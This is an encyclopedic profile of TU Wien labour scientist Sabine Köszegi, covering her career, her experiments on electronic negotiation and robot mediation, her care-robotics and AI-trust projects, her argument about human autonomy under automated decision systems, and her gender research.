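# Sabine Köszegi: academic career, research and AI policy advice

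## What was Sabine Köszegi's path to the chair of labour science at TU Wien?

Sabine Theresia Köszegi is professor of labour science and organization at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. She has held the chair since 2009 and publishes mostly under the spelling "Koeszegi". Her early research was on how people negotiate via computer and on gender in organizations. Since about 2016 she has worked increasingly on robots and artificial intelligence. She has also advised public bodies on AI since 2017, when she became chair of the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (the Robotics Council).

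Labour science, or *Arbeitswissenschaft* in German, is the study of how people organize work and how technology and organization affect workers. This largely explains why governments came to ask a labour scholar about AI, since they needed to understand how a robot would change the job of the person next to it as well as what an engineer could tell them about its abilities. TU Wien's *How new tech is changing the world of work* reports Köszegi's view that new technologies change every job, and that people should use them to work better, not to replace workers.

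Labour science draws on the idea that people, tasks, rules and machines form a single socio-technical system, in which changing one part changes the others. If a hospital ward introduces a robot, for example, the nurses' tasks change, and so do the rules about who is responsible for a mistake. Most of Köszegi's work at TU Wien uses this idea, though she came to it through business studies.

### Business studies, consulting and a thesis on trust

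The fullest record of Köszegi's career is her curriculum vitae, TU Wien's *Sabine Theresia Köszegi* (7 May 2025). She studied business administration at WU Wien, Vienna's university of economics and business, from September 1989 to December 1994, and spent the autumn of 1992 at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Her TU Wien profile, also titled *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, lists her as fourth among WU's best graduates of 1994.

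Köszegi started working before she finished her studies. From May 1994 to August 1996 she did organizational development and change management at KSB-Consulting, which her CV lists together with Bank Austria. Change management means helping an organization's staff through a restructuring or the arrival of a new system. She then spent five months working on organizational change at Andersen Consulting, now Accenture. These are the only jobs outside universities in her CV, and they gave her almost three years of practical experience in what she would later study.

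In February 1997 she moved to the University of Vienna's business school as an assistant professor and began a doctorate there. An older biography, European Forum Alpbach's *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, dates the assistant professorship from 2000, the year she completed the doctorate, and may leave out the years before the degree. The 2025 CV gives months as well as years, so 1997 is the better date.

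Köszegi's thesis, published as *Vertrauen in virtuellen Unternehmen* (2001), was about trust in virtual enterprises, which are groups of separate firms that work together, largely over computer networks, as if they were one company. The partners have no common boss to settle disputes or punish cheating, and their staff may seldom meet. Each firm has to decide how far to rely on others whose work it cannot easily check. The problem is therefore as much about managing relationships as about technology, and the book's library record lists both trust and relationship management among its subjects. The University of Vienna gave the thesis its Silbermayr prize in 2001.

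Köszegi continued to work on the subject, writing a chapter on trust and risk in virtual organizations in 2002 and an article on how negotiators from different organizations build trust in 2004. From 2004 to 2006 she was a key researcher in VERITAS, a European Union project on virtual enterprises in industry. In 2018 the word "trust" appeared again in the title of a doctoral college about robots.

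By then she had spent many years on electronic negotiation, which was her main field at the University of Vienna. She also travelled a good deal:

- In the summer of 2002 she was a guest researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Laxenburg, outside Vienna.
- She spent the autumn of 2003 at the University of Ottawa.
- She spent the autumn of 2005 at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne.
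- In December 2006 she visited National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan.

In July 2006 the University of Vienna granted her the venia docendi for business administration, the right to teach the subject independently at an Austrian university. Scholars gain this right through the habilitation, a further qualification after the doctorate. She became associate professor that October and stayed until December 2008.

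Candidates for a chair at a German-speaking university give an appointment lecture, and the CV lists Köszegi's. She spoke at Passau, in the month of her venia, on negotiation across cultures. In June 2008 she gave two more lectures, one at a private management university and one, titled "Electronic Negotiations", at TU Wien. Her negotiation research was relevant to labour science because it was already about people whose dealings with each other depend on software. In October 2009, when she already held the Vienna chair, she gave another appointment lecture in Linz, but she stayed at TU Wien.

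### The chair

Köszegi's research unit, Labor Science and Organization, belongs to the university's Institute of Management Science. According to TU Wien, the unit works on technical support for negotiation and conflict resolution, new forms of working, and the effects of robotics and AI on workplaces and society. She headed the whole institute in 2014 and 2015, and her CV of May 2025 lists her as its head again. From 2013 to 2022 she also sat on the university's Senate, an elected body whose duties include deciding on curricula.

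Her job has included teaching managers from the start. From 2009 to 2020 she was academic director of a professional MBA in entrepreneurship and innovation that TU Wien ran with WU Wien. She now directs a successor program whose title also includes digitalization. Her regular courses include organization theory, international negotiation, "Technology, Work and Organization" and "Gendered Organizations". TU Wien gave her an award for innovative teaching in 2010.

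Köszegi also visited Victoria University in Melbourne in early 2012 and was a guest professor of gender studies at Bielefeld from October 2021 to January 2022. Her undated profile on the university's website still lists the Bielefeld post as current, along with a fellowship at the Brussels think tank Bruegel that ended in 2023.

After moving to a technical university, Köszegi began working with engineers on machines and vehicles. Her largest project of the first years was still about negotiation, and she led it from 2009 to 2012 with funding from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF). She was also a key researcher in a project on light rail vehicles that Bombardier Austria paid for (2008–2011) and in a European project on a standard driver's desk for trains (2009–2012). Another project (2010–2013) was about what a human–machine interface needs to suit women as well as men. Other people led these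 three projects, and none was about AI, but through them she was thinking about people at control panels well before she turned to robots.

### Robots, by way of mediation

In July 2016 the philosopher Johanna Seibt began a large project at Aarhus University in Denmark on social robots, which have some ability to interact with people as people do with each other. Aarhus University's *Studies in Integrative Social Robotics* argues that, because nobody can foresee the long-term effects on society of using such robots widely, research on them should include the humanities and social sciences from the beginning, so that regulation need not come after the fact. Twenty-five researchers from eleven disciplines and seven countries took part. According to Aarhus University, the Carlsberg Foundation paid 15,210,900 Danish kroner (roughly €2 million) for the whole project. Köszegi was a collaborator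 and key researcher from 2016 to 2021, and the project closed in February 2025.

Her part in the project built directly on her earlier work. The sub-project, "Fair proxy mediation", examined whether people in a conflict would see a social robot as a fair mediator. According to TU Wien's *Integrative Social Robotics*, the researchers compared four settings: no mediator, a human mediator, mediation by computer, and a telenoid, a robot through which a hidden human operator speaks. Köszegi and her colleague Michael Filzmoser designed the experiment and the dispute that the participants had to negotiate. They also adapted VienNA, an expert system for mediation by computer, for the study.

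From October 2017 to June 2018 she was a research fellow at the Research Unit for Robophilosophy, the Aarhus unit that ran the project. The unit's undated staff list, Aarhus University's *Researchers*, gives her fields as cyber-physical production and assistive systems, electronic negotiation and mediation, and gender and identity in science and engineering. It lists artificial intelligence beside Filzmoser's name but not hers.

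Köszegi became chair of the Robotics Council in 2017, when the Danish project was a year old and she had not yet led a robot project of her own. She brought two decades of work on organizations, trust and people who deal with each other through machines, rather than a long record in robotics. Her robot research and advisory work then grew at the same time.

### The projects she led

The first big robot project Köszegi directed was "Trust in Robots – Trusting Robots", a doctoral college that opened at TU Wien in September 2018. A doctoral college is a group of doctoral students who work on one shared theme with supervisors from several fields. Köszegi coordinated the college with the roboticist Markus Vincze. According to her CV, it ran from 2018 to 2022 with a budget of €1.5 million from the university. TU Wien's *DK TrustRobots*, a page about one of the theses, gives an end date of August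 2021, but that may only be when that one position ended.

The college started from the premise that people must either keep full control of a machine at all times or be able to rely on a machine they do not control. For the second case, TU Wien says the students were to study when trust in an autonomous system is appropriate, when it would be wiser to withhold it, and which experiences with a robot should change a person's mind. The college covered ten linked topics, including body language, scene understanding, safety and the division of labour. Christina Schmidbauer, for example, studied how to divide assembly work between people and collaborative robots. The disciplines included mechanical engineering, architecture, linguistics and ethics.

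The college aimed to find out when people ought to trust a robot, and also to build trust into robots. Köszegi and Vincze (2022) keep both aims in *Trust in Robots*, the book that came out of the college. They warn that robots may threaten privacy, safety and autonomy, and they call building trust in such systems necessary. The aims are in some tension, because a robot that is good at winning trust may win more than it deserves. Building trust into robots is therefore safe only if the college succeeds in finding out when people ought to trust them.

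Köszegi also worked on two smaller projects at the same time. She was principal investigator of a study of trust in automated personal assistants (2020–2022), for which Mercedes-Benz paid €200,000. In 2020 she worked with Eric Hilgendorf of the University of Würzburg on a €100,000 project about humans and robots.

Köszegi's next large subject was care for the elderly. After a short preparatory grant in late 2020, FWF awarded €1,009,339 to "Caring Robots // Robotic Care", which runs from 1 April 2022 to 31 March 2027 with Köszegi as coordinator. When the project began, hardly anyone used care robots, although developers had built them to take pressure off the care system and had made them smarter. In TU Wien's *Care robotics*, Köszegi argues that researchers must rethink the technology within the socio-technical context of care. TU Wien's *Caring Robots // Robotic Care* adds that earlier attempts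 to involve carers and patients had still been mostly technology-driven.

The team therefore asked what robots in care should do before asking what they could do. The project uses participatory design, in which future users help shape the product from the outset. Caritas Wien, the Catholic charity, contributes its knowledge of care, and the Technical Museum in Vienna helps involve the public. The researchers planned case studies of increasing difficulty, from care homes to mobile care to round-the-clock care in private homes, and aimed to finish with a prototype tested in real care settings. FWF classes the project as half sociology, with the rest split between computer science and electrical engineering. This mix is unusual for robotics and fits the argument that the technology was only part of the problem.

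Its output so far includes privacy studies and design workshops with residents and care workers. Some of it is not about robots in the ordinary sense, such as a prototype that uses audio recordings of care work and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help carers with documentation. Such help is a good answer if one starts from what care should have rather than from what a robot can do.

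Köszegi still led the project in May 2026, its fifth year, according to a press text from APA-OTS (2026). The programme of TU Austria's *Techno-Economics Colloquium* (2026) lists her in April 2026 as the supervising professor of a TU Wien doctoral candidate who works on privacy in elderly care.

Austria's innovation ministry initiated the Austrian Lab for AI Trust, which runs from 1 September 2024 to 28 February 2027. The lab focuses more on the AI that offices, schools and newsrooms already use than on robots. Köszegi's CV lists her as its coordinator, but the funding agency's record, FFG's *Austrian Lab for AI Trust* (2026), lists the firm winnovation consulting as coordinator and her institute as a partner, along with the Austrian press agency APA and the company leiwand.ai. The funder's record is the safer source here, and the CV may refer to TU Wien's share of the work. FFG lists no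 budget.

TU Wien's *ALAIT* starts from the observation that trust in AI is declining in Austria. The partners want to respond with clear information about what AI systems do, norms for their use, and training for the people who work with them. They are developing a new form of technology assessment and testing it in discussions with the trades and professions concerned.

One product is a "Risk Radar". The Austrian Lab for AI Trust's *AI-Based Offensive Speech Detection in Social Media* explains that the radar rates an AI application by combining the risk from the setting in which people use it with the software's degree of autonomy. The same program can therefore be harmless in one organization and risky in another. In September 2026 the partners offered the method to companies, non-profit organizations and public offices in an online workshop, the Austrian Lab for AI Trust's *KI aktiv gestalten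 oder beherrscht werden?* ("Actively shape AI or be ruled by it?"). The workshop promised them a way to judge an AI application early enough to shape how their staff would work with it.

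## What did her research on negotiation and computer decision support find?

Before she turned to robots, Köszegi mostly studied people who negotiate through computer programs called negotiation support systems. The simplest of these only transmit and store messages and offers. More advanced ones also score the offers, so that negotiators can compare packages that differ on several points. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Principal’s Preferences in Inspire Negotiation Support System*, Gregory Kersten developed Inspire, the first such system on the web, in the early 1990s, and researchers still use it more than any other.

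### How a system scores an offer

Before the bargaining starts, each party gives the system weights and scores. The weights show how much each issue matters to that party, and they add up to 1. The scores, say from 0 to 100, show how good each possible term would be. The system multiplies each score by the weight of its issue and adds up the results.

In this invented example, a buyer and a seller have to agree on price and delivery. Offer A has a lower price but slower delivery than offer B. The buyer weights price at 0.6 and delivery at 0.4, while the seller weights them at 0.7 and 0.3.

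| Party | Offer | Price score | Delivery score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A | 80 | 20 | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 |
| Buyer | B | 50 | 90 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66 |
| Seller | A | 30 | 60 | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 |
| Seller | B | 60 | 40 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 |

Both parties do better with B. The buyer loses 18 weighted points on price but gains 28 on delivery, while the seller gains 21 on price and loses only 6 on delivery. Neither may notice this from messages alone. If they hear only that the buyer finds the price too high and the seller would rather not hurry, they may settle on A or give up.

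Negotiation researchers call an agreement integrative if it creates joint gains in this way, and distributive if it only divides a fixed amount. The totals are only as accurate as the weights people enter. The buyer's 66 and the seller's 54 are also on separate scales, so comparing them doesn't show who got the better deal.

### Live and delayed bargaining

Software can affect a negotiation even when it doesn't score offers. Pesendorfer and Koeszegi (2006), in *Hot Versus Cool Behavioural Styles in Electronic Negotiations*, compared live, chat-like negotiations with ones in which people wrote to each other over days. Both groups used SimpleNS, a platform that only stores and passes on messages and offers.

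One hundred people, mostly graduate students, played buyers and sellers for course credit. In 2003, 25 pairs of students from Vienna and Taiwan had three weeks to reach a deal. In 2005, another 25 pairs sat in computer rooms in Vienna and had 45 minutes. Pesendorfer and Köszegi divided the transcripts into 4,418 units, each expressing one thought. Two coders independently sorted these into 42 categories and agreed closely.

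Both groups wrote about the same number of words, but the live negotiators sent 19 messages each, while the others sent five. The live negotiators also bargained harder. The researchers classed each negotiator as a high or low user of each kind of statement. Among the live negotiators, 66% were high users of negative emotion and 40% were high users of pressure, compared with 14% and 6% of the others. The negotiators with more time gave more information and made more concessions.

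Seventeen of the 25 pairs in the slower exchange reached a deal, compared with 14 of the 25 pairs who negotiated live, but the difference was not statistically significant. The slower pairs were happier with their agreements and found the talks friendlier.

Neither group could see or hear the other side, so the lack of faces and voices, which many earlier researchers had blamed for online hostility, cannot alone explain why one group was so much more heated. Pesendorfer and Koeszegi attribute the difference to the pressure to answer at once, and they recommend delayed exchange where strong emotions are likely.

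This advice is sensible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of reply speed. The live group also had far less time in total, and a tight deadline alone could make people pushy. Culture is a smaller concern, because most results held when the researchers left out the Taiwanese students, although the overall difference in emotional statements was no longer significant. The satisfaction figures are weaker, since only 32 of the 50 slow negotiators rated their agreement, while all 50 live ones did. Unexpectedly, the live negotiators expressed understanding for the other side more often. The researchers suggest that this may have been a tactic, but it could equally have been sympathy.

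### Charts and help with deadlock

*Shall We Dance?* (Gettinger, Koeszegi and Schoop, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment that tested what happens when a system shows negotiators more information. Negotiators saw the information in a table, a history graph or a "dance graph". A history graph shows how the value of the offers changes over time, while a dance graph plots each offer by its value to both sides. If offer B were better than offer A for both parties, it would appear above and to the right of A, so both could quickly see that it was better.

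The graphs encouraged integrative bargaining. They also led people to use non-compensatory strategies, such as rejecting any offer that fails on one issue, however good the rest is. This is curious because a weighted total lets a high score on one issue make up for a low score on another.

When negotiators had information about their opponents' preferences, they reached better outcomes but were less satisfied. A designer who judged systems by user satisfaction would therefore have chosen the one that led to worse outcomes. One plausible reason for the lower satisfaction is that negotiators could see what their opponents had gained. In the invented example, a buyer who gains 10 points may resent a seller who gains 15, even though the two scales are not comparable.

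The experiment was part of e-Nego-motion, Köszegi's large negotiation project at TU Wien, which FWF funded with €233,488. Her team compared software that analyses offers, software that helps with deadlocks and software that improves communication. It measured the value of the deal, satisfaction and the relationship between the parties.

The project produced less on emotion than its name suggests. Emotions were one of its keywords, and its publications include a 2009 article by Griessmair, "Exploring the Cognitive-Emotional Fugue in Electronic Negotiations". However, the final report has no specific finding about emotion. Köszegi's CV lists a September 2015 talk on how to measure feelings during an electronic negotiation, so this was evidently still an open problem for her.

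The clearest practical finding in the final report is that users had trouble deciding whether and when they needed the system's help. The report concludes that a system should monitor the negotiation constantly and step in if necessary. That makes sense if the aim is a better deal, but it also gives the software more control, which Köszegi later warned about.

Electronic mediation was one way to step in. Druckman, Mitterhofer and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving impasses in e-negotiation*, tested the expert system VienNA on people who negotiated with delays between messages. Filzmoser and Köszegi were the other two authors. VienNA works in three stages:

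- **Diagnosis:** each negotiator answers questions about the issues and the talks so far. The system calculates how flexible each side is and forecasts an outcome, such as no agreement or a fair one.
- **Analysis:** the system picks out the answers that point to a source of trouble, such as a very complex issue.
- **Advice:** the system suggests a remedy. For a complex issue, this could be to split it into parts and settle them one by one.

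The researchers compared negotiators who had access to VienNA with a control group. The system did not lead to more agreements overall, and only advice about fairness increased their number. Negotiators with access made larger concessions and reciprocated more of their opponent's concessions, but both effects were modest (correlations of about 0.2, where 0 would mean no effect).

### A robot as mediator

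For the Danish robot project, Köszegi worked with Druckman, Adrian, Damholdt, Filzmoser, Seibt and Vestergaard on *Who is Best at Mediating a Social Conflict?* (2021). The study delivered VienNA's advice on a screen, through a human mediator and through the telenoid robot, while a control group had no mediator.

The researchers recruited 286 people from a participant pool at Aarhus University and paired each woman with a man. The pairs played the representatives of Sarah and Peter, co-owners of a company who want to split it up. Sarah wants to work on diabetes and Peter on Alzheimer's disease. The pairs had to divide five things, including a patent that could go to only one of the owners. They could solve this by selling the patent to an investor who was interested in both plans. Each side knew only part of this, so they could find the solution only by sharing information.

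Each pair talked for 15 minutes. In the three mediated groups, each person then had a 25-minute session with the mediator, and the pair negotiated for up to 30 minutes more. The researchers left out pairs who agreed in the first round. The article gives group sizes of 42 to 44 "dyads", but these figures add up only if they count people, which would leave 127 pairs.

The robot did best. Compared with no mediation, the effect size for the number of agreements was 0.41 with the robot, 0.30 with the screen and 0.17 with the human mediator. Researchers usually call 0.3 a medium effect. The robot group also found more integrative solutions, was the most satisfied with its results, and reached half of all the agreements that went beyond the options in the script. The article won the journal's best-paper award in 2022.

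Druckman and colleagues report that pairs reached significantly more agreements with the robot than with the human mediator (z = 1.9, p = 0.032), but this lead is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The z value passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which is hard to justify here because the researchers had predicted no difference. In the comparison with the control group, some of the benefit may have come from extra time to think, because the control pairs had a five-minute break while the mediated pairs had 50 minutes in which to be advised or to wait.

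Participants also did not rate the robot as more likely than the human or the screen to lead to a fair agreement. The study had been prompted by the project's philosophers, who proposed that a robot without visible age, sex or ethnicity would seem fairer than a person. Participants could still hear whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and women in particular rated male voices and male mediators higher.

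The researchers suspect that the robot's novelty made people more creative. If so, the effect might fade as people got used to the robot. A person spoke through the robot and followed a script, so the result concerns how advice is delivered, not whether a machine can mediate by itself.

All four experiments were simulations, so no participant lost a real company or had to work with the other side afterwards. The results are good evidence of how a change in software can change behaviour, but weaker evidence of how large the change would be in a real dispute.

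### The argument about autonomy

In all these experiments, people made the decisions with help from software. In June 2021 Köszegi gave a keynote to negotiation researchers on whether algorithmic decision support endangers human autonomy. She developed her answer in a chapter, "Automated Decision Systems: Why Human Autonomy is at Stake", in Szapiro and Kacprzyk's *Collective Decisions* (2022). She also set out the argument step by step in her slides for a September 2022 summer school, Köszegi (2022), *Automated/Algorithmic Decision Systems*.

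Köszegi starts from the difference between judging and calculating. Following the philosopher John Searle, she holds that AI systems apply rules to symbols without understanding what the symbols mean. People therefore have to make the judgments before the system runs. They decide what it should optimize, which data are relevant and how to measure something as vague as an applicant's suitability for a job. These choices build their values into the system, so having a machine produce the results does not make them neutral.

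Köszegi treats autonomy as self-determination. Judging from the threats she describes, it requires people to know their options, form their own judgment without manipulation, have real control over the decision and take responsibility for it.

An automated decision system can undermine all of these without forbidding anything. In *What digital change has to do with autonomy and self-determination*, Oran summarizes a 2020 essay in which Köszegi made an earlier version of this argument. When software preselects products or news, people do not know what it left out. A company with a detailed profile of people can steer their behaviour. People who trust a system also tend to doubt themselves. In one experiment Oran mentions, people stuck to the results of facial recognition software even when the results were obviously wrong.

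Köszegi draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in the 1980s, to explain how the damage at work can build up over time. Companies automate the easy tasks and leave people to supervise the machine and step in when it fails. But people lose skills they do not use, so they are least prepared when they are needed most. They also have to supervise a system that their employer bought because it was supposed to be better than they were. If something goes wrong, it is unclear who is responsible.

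Köszegi proposes designing systems that people can oversee and whose results they can understand. She distinguishes three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it in use. With a human in command, people decide whether and when to use the system, and can override it. It follows from her argument that these measures help little if the person in charge no longer has the skill or confidence to disagree with the system.

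There is a serious argument against keeping a person in charge of decisions that software can make. Software does not get tired, and it can apply the same rule to the thousandth applicant as to the first. If it makes fewer mistakes than people do, keeping a person in charge harms patients and applicants. Köszegi accepts that reducing human error is a reason to use such systems, but she argues that they perform far below expectations. She cites an analysis of 133 AI systems in which about half showed gender bias. The analysis does not show whether the people who would otherwise have decided were any less biased, so it does not settle the argument.

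Part of her argument would still hold if the system were perfectly accurate, because the worker would still have lost control of the decision. How much that matters depends on the case. Someone applying for a benefit mainly wants the right decision, and the clerk's autonomy is a poor reason to accept more wrong ones. Her argument is much stronger where accuracy depends on someone noticing the system's mistakes. Consistency does not protect against those mistakes, because a consistent system repeats them in every similar case.

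It also helps to separate two threats to autonomy that Köszegi discusses together. In *Human autonomy at risk*, Prunkl (2024) distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, which is roughly whether people's wishes and values are their own, from autonomy as agency, which is whether they can act on them. Manipulation through profiling mainly threatens authenticity, while a system that decides in an employee's place threatens agency. Better protection against manipulation would not return that decision to the employee.

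### The talk of 2026

Köszegi returned to the employee's position in a 2026 talk at WU Vienna, *Der überflüssige Mensch?* ("The superfluous human?"). In the ideal arrangement, she said, AI supports an employee, who decides and deals with the client. In practice, she argued, the AI often decides and the employee only passes the result on.

Wihlborg and colleagues (2016) found evidence of this when they interviewed staff at a Swedish government agency that used software to assess applications for benefits. The staff were still formally responsible for the decisions, but they increasingly saw themselves as go-betweens who kept the system running, and they were convinced that the system could not be wrong.

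Köszegi's first thesis was that the effect of AI on work depends on which of two stories prevails. She traces one to Alan Turing, in which machines replace inefficient and fallible people. She traces the other to the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, in which machines take over what people find hard and leave them more room for creative and meaningful work. In this thesis she gives little weight to costs and competition, which, like stories, influence what companies buy and build.

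Her second thesis was that short-term gains in efficiency endanger the long-term ability of individuals, organizations and society to innovate. She drew on Shaw and Nave (2026), who distinguish handing a task to a tool to support one's own thinking from giving up the thinking itself, which they call "cognitive surrender". In the experiment she described, people with AI support rarely overrode its wrong answers, and neither rewards nor feedback removed the effect. She also cited Fügener and colleagues (2021), who found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike.

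The second finding is more relevant to innovation, since a group whose members all give the same answer has fewer ideas to choose from. But both findings are about how people perform particular tasks, so they are limited evidence about a whole society's capacity to innovate. Köszegi also presented US payroll data with a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. If this continues, fewer people will get the early experience that makes them experts, which would support her thesis more directly than the experiments do.

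The third thesis was that technology is not fate. Köszegi argued that lasting gains require employers to invest heavily in people as well as in AI, and developers to build tools that strengthen users' autonomy, expertise and confidence. She recommended considering both what AI can do and what workers want to hand over. Tasks that AI can do and workers would gladly give up are obvious candidates for automation. She called the choice politically and ethically sensitive when AI can do a task but workers want to keep it.

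## What did she find about gender and working conditions?

Köszegi first studied gender in online bargaining. *Gender Salience in Electronic Negotiations* (Koeszegi, Pesendorfer and Stolz, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment on whether men and women negotiate differently by computer and whether it matters who they negotiate with. Gender is "salient" when people notice it and act on it. It might matter less in online negotiations because text carries far fewer personal cues than a face-to-face meeting.

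Men and women still behaved much as the stereotypes predict. Women gave more information about their interests and needs and yielded more, while men were more persuasive and competitive. When negotiating with a friend, men looked for joint gains significantly more often, but women changed little. Neither adapted much to the gender of the other negotiator, which the researchers took as a sign that gender is less salient online.

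This kind of design can show whether a different partner changes someone's behaviour, because an experimenter can decide who negotiates with whom. But the differences between the men and the women are only associations, because an experimenter can't assign gender. They may come from upbringing, bargaining experience or anything else in which the two groups differ.

Varying whether people know their partner's gender tests salience more directly. Huang and Low (2018), in *The Myth of the Male Negotiator*, found that men were at a disadvantage when negotiators could talk, compared with a game without communication, and that this happened because the partner's gender was public. Men used tough tactics less often against women, although those tactics worked. Knowing a partner's gender can therefore change behaviour considerably, even if Köszegi's negotiators adapted little.

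Researchers can't assign people a gender, but hiring experiments largely avoid this problem because a researcher can put a man's name on some copies of an application and a woman's name on others. If evaluators rate the copies differently, the name must be the cause. In 2012 Köszegi presented a personnel selection experiment on gender bias with Keinert-Kisin and Hatzinger. One of their two conference papers was called "What's in a name?" and the other was about junior talent in science and technology. Both appear in FEMtech's list of her publications, *Univ.Prof. Dr. Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, which gives no sample sizes or results. The list runs to 2017 and includes no journal article on the experiment, so although its design was well suited to showing cause, the experiment has added little to the published evidence.

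### Bullying in the Austrian army

In 2007 an army officer asked Köszegi's team to study the bullying he had taken part in as a trainee. Only two women in his year had made it to the academy. Their classmates withheld information from them and grunted like pigs when they spoke, and the commander tolerated and even encouraged this. Both women had left by the end of the year.

*The War against the Female Soldier?* (Koeszegi, Zedlacher and Hudribusch, 2014) reports the results of a paper-based survey of soldiers conducted between 2009 and 2011. Austria had opened all military careers to women in 1998, but only 363 women were serving at the time of writing, about 1.8% of professional soldiers. More than 58% of women dropped out.

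In the survey, 6.5% of soldiers had suffered bullying, meaning severe aggression by a group over a long period. Women were significantly more vulnerable. Almost half of the soldiers had seen aggressive acts against women, and one in ten admitted committing them. Bullying was most common in training centres and combat units, and it was associated with a focus on power and traditional masculine norms. Support units focused more on the task, had a better attitude to women and reported less aggression.

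The survey can show that these things occur together, but not that masculine norms cause bullying. Aggressive people may choose combat units, for example. The same questionnaire asked about both culture and aggression, so soldiers who had suffered bullying may have described their unit more harshly. A whole platoon can witness the same incident, so the "almost half" figure doesn't measure how many incidents occurred. The one-in-ten figure is more likely to be too low, because people tend to underreport their own misconduct.

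Despite the article's title, most of the victims were probably men. If the sample resembled the professional army, 1,000 respondents would include only 18 women but about 65 victims. This fits the researchers' argument that hypermasculine groups also mistreat men who do not meet their standards.

### Women in science and engineering

Köszegi also studied her own employer, TU Wien, whose Rectorate commissioned the Leaky Pipeline study (2010–2013). According to TU Wien's *Organization, Gender & Diversity*, the study examined horizontal gender segregation, in which men and women work in different fields, and vertical segregation, in which they hold different ranks. The "leaky pipeline" is a common image for the loss of women from one career stage to the next.

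TU Wien's description gives no results, but conference papers from those years show the team's approach. The papers covered student dropout, career networks and resistance to change at the university. Statistics can show at which stage women leave but not why, so the dropout research combined them with qualitative methods. It also considered how gender interacts with other characteristics, and a later article by Guenther and Köszegi examined gender and migration background together. One of the 2012 papers was about the conflicting roles of researchers who study gender inside their own organization. This was difficult for the team because the university's leadership was their employer, their client and part of what they were studying.

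Köszegi also asked women scientists to describe their own lives. *Breaking Patterns?* (Haas, Koeszegi and Zedlacher, 2016) analyses 15 life stories from science, engineering and technology. It draws on token theory, which is about people in such a small minority that others see them mainly as representatives of their group. The women could start their stories wherever they liked, because the researchers wanted to know how they presented themselves as well as what had happened to them.

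In a post for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, the authors described the case of a biochemist they call Irene. She had more international publications than anyone else at her level in the department, but a male colleague got the tenure-track job. Her boss told her that the colleague was better by "an undefined factor" and, as a man, would find it easier to combine a career with private life.

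Irene used what the researchers call a difference strategy. She stressed that she was a woman and described the obstacles this had brought. Other women used a similarity strategy. They played down discrimination and said that anyone good enough would be treated the same as a man. Haas and her co-authors conclude that neither strategy changes the masculine norms of the field.

Fifteen interviews can show how women make sense of their careers, but not how common each strategy is. They are also weak evidence for the conclusion about norms. Testing that conclusion would have required following departments over time to see whether anything changed as women spoke up or fitted in.

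In 2020 Köszegi won a Käthe Leichter Prize, named after a Viennese social scientist who studied working women. Bruegel's *Sabine T. Koeszegi* describes it as an award for excellence in gender studies and equality in the world of work. Her prize came from the minister for digital and economic affairs, according to the official list of winners, Bundeskanzleramt's *Jahresliste der Preisträgerinnen des Käthe Leichter-Preises von 1991 bis 2023*. Each Käthe Leichter Prize was worth €2,500 in 2018, according to the University of Graz. Köszegi's award was not the Käthe Leichter State Prize, which a speaker in the Austrian Parliament explained was separate.

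### The vicious circle of digital inequality

As a visiting fellow at Bruegel, Köszegi worked on gender for its project on the future of work. She and the economist Estrella Gómez-Herrera wrote a working paper, *A gender perspective on artificial intelligence and jobs* (2022), that connects the themes of her earlier studies to AI. They argue that gender inequality and automation reinforce each other, and conclude from existing studies that AI will make inequality in the labour market somewhat worse.

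Köszegi went through the circle in a 2025 slide deck, BMFWF's *Teufelskreis der digitalen Chancenungleichheit* ("Vicious circle of unequal digital opportunities"), which Austria's ministry for women, science and research published. Some of its evidence is newer than the paper. The circle has six parts:

1. Stereotypes assign care and housework to women. In Europe, women do 2.6 times as much unpaid work as men on average.
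2. Girls have little confidence in themselves even when they do well, and choose different subjects from boys. The gender split between fields of study has hardly changed in 20 years.
3. Men and women therefore end up in different jobs, at different ranks and on different pay. Women make up 12% of AI researchers, and the EU's gender pay gap is 14.1%.
4. Automation threatens women more, because their jobs involve more routine tasks. About 11% of women workers are at high risk of having their jobs automated.
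5. AI systems discriminate, partly because women are missing from the data. Discrimination and toxic content are among the most common problems in a database of about 1,000 AI incidents.
6. Women have less access to the technology. In an Austrian survey, the people most open to AI tended to be young, highly educated and male. Their dominance confirms the stereotype that technology is for men, and the circle starts again.

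The evidence on education and jobs is strong. *Inclusive digital economy* (Christie, 2024) reports that 9.2% of male graduates in the EU have a degree in information and communication technology, compared with 2.4% of female graduates. EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency, reports that only one in five specialists in the field is a woman. The sixth part also has some support. Euronews (2025) reports a survey of finance and manufacturing workers in which AI users were more likely to be men, and there were some signs of a gap even within the same occupation.

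The fourth link, from automation to worse jobs for women, is the weakest. The 11% figure has no matching figure for men, so it cannot show that women are at greater risk. Köszegi also cites a finding that a 10% increase in automation widens the gender pay gap by 1.8%. On her slide, she presents this as an effect of AI, but the evidence is about robots and other automation, which raised men's earnings in medium- and high-skilled jobs, mainly in countries that were already very unequal. Chatbots affect different workers, so the figure is a poor guide to how chatbots will affect the pay gap.

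An estimate of which jobs AI could change also doesn't measure how many jobs will be lost. Köszegi discussed this problem in the podcast *Is tech redefining the workplace for women?* (Nurski and Porcaro, 2021). According to Christie's summary of the conversation, most studies measure only what employers could automate and leave out the economic and practical reasons why they might not.

The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Emerging Europe's *Mind the AI gender gap* cites an analysis by the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn in which AI was disrupting the jobs of 33.7% of working women in the United States, compared with 25.5% of men. But *AI and Women's Employment in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined actual changes in women's share of employment in 16 countries, and Euronews reports that female employment rose in jobs exposed to AI. That finding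 is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation is pushing women out of those jobs, though they could still lose out on pay or promotion.

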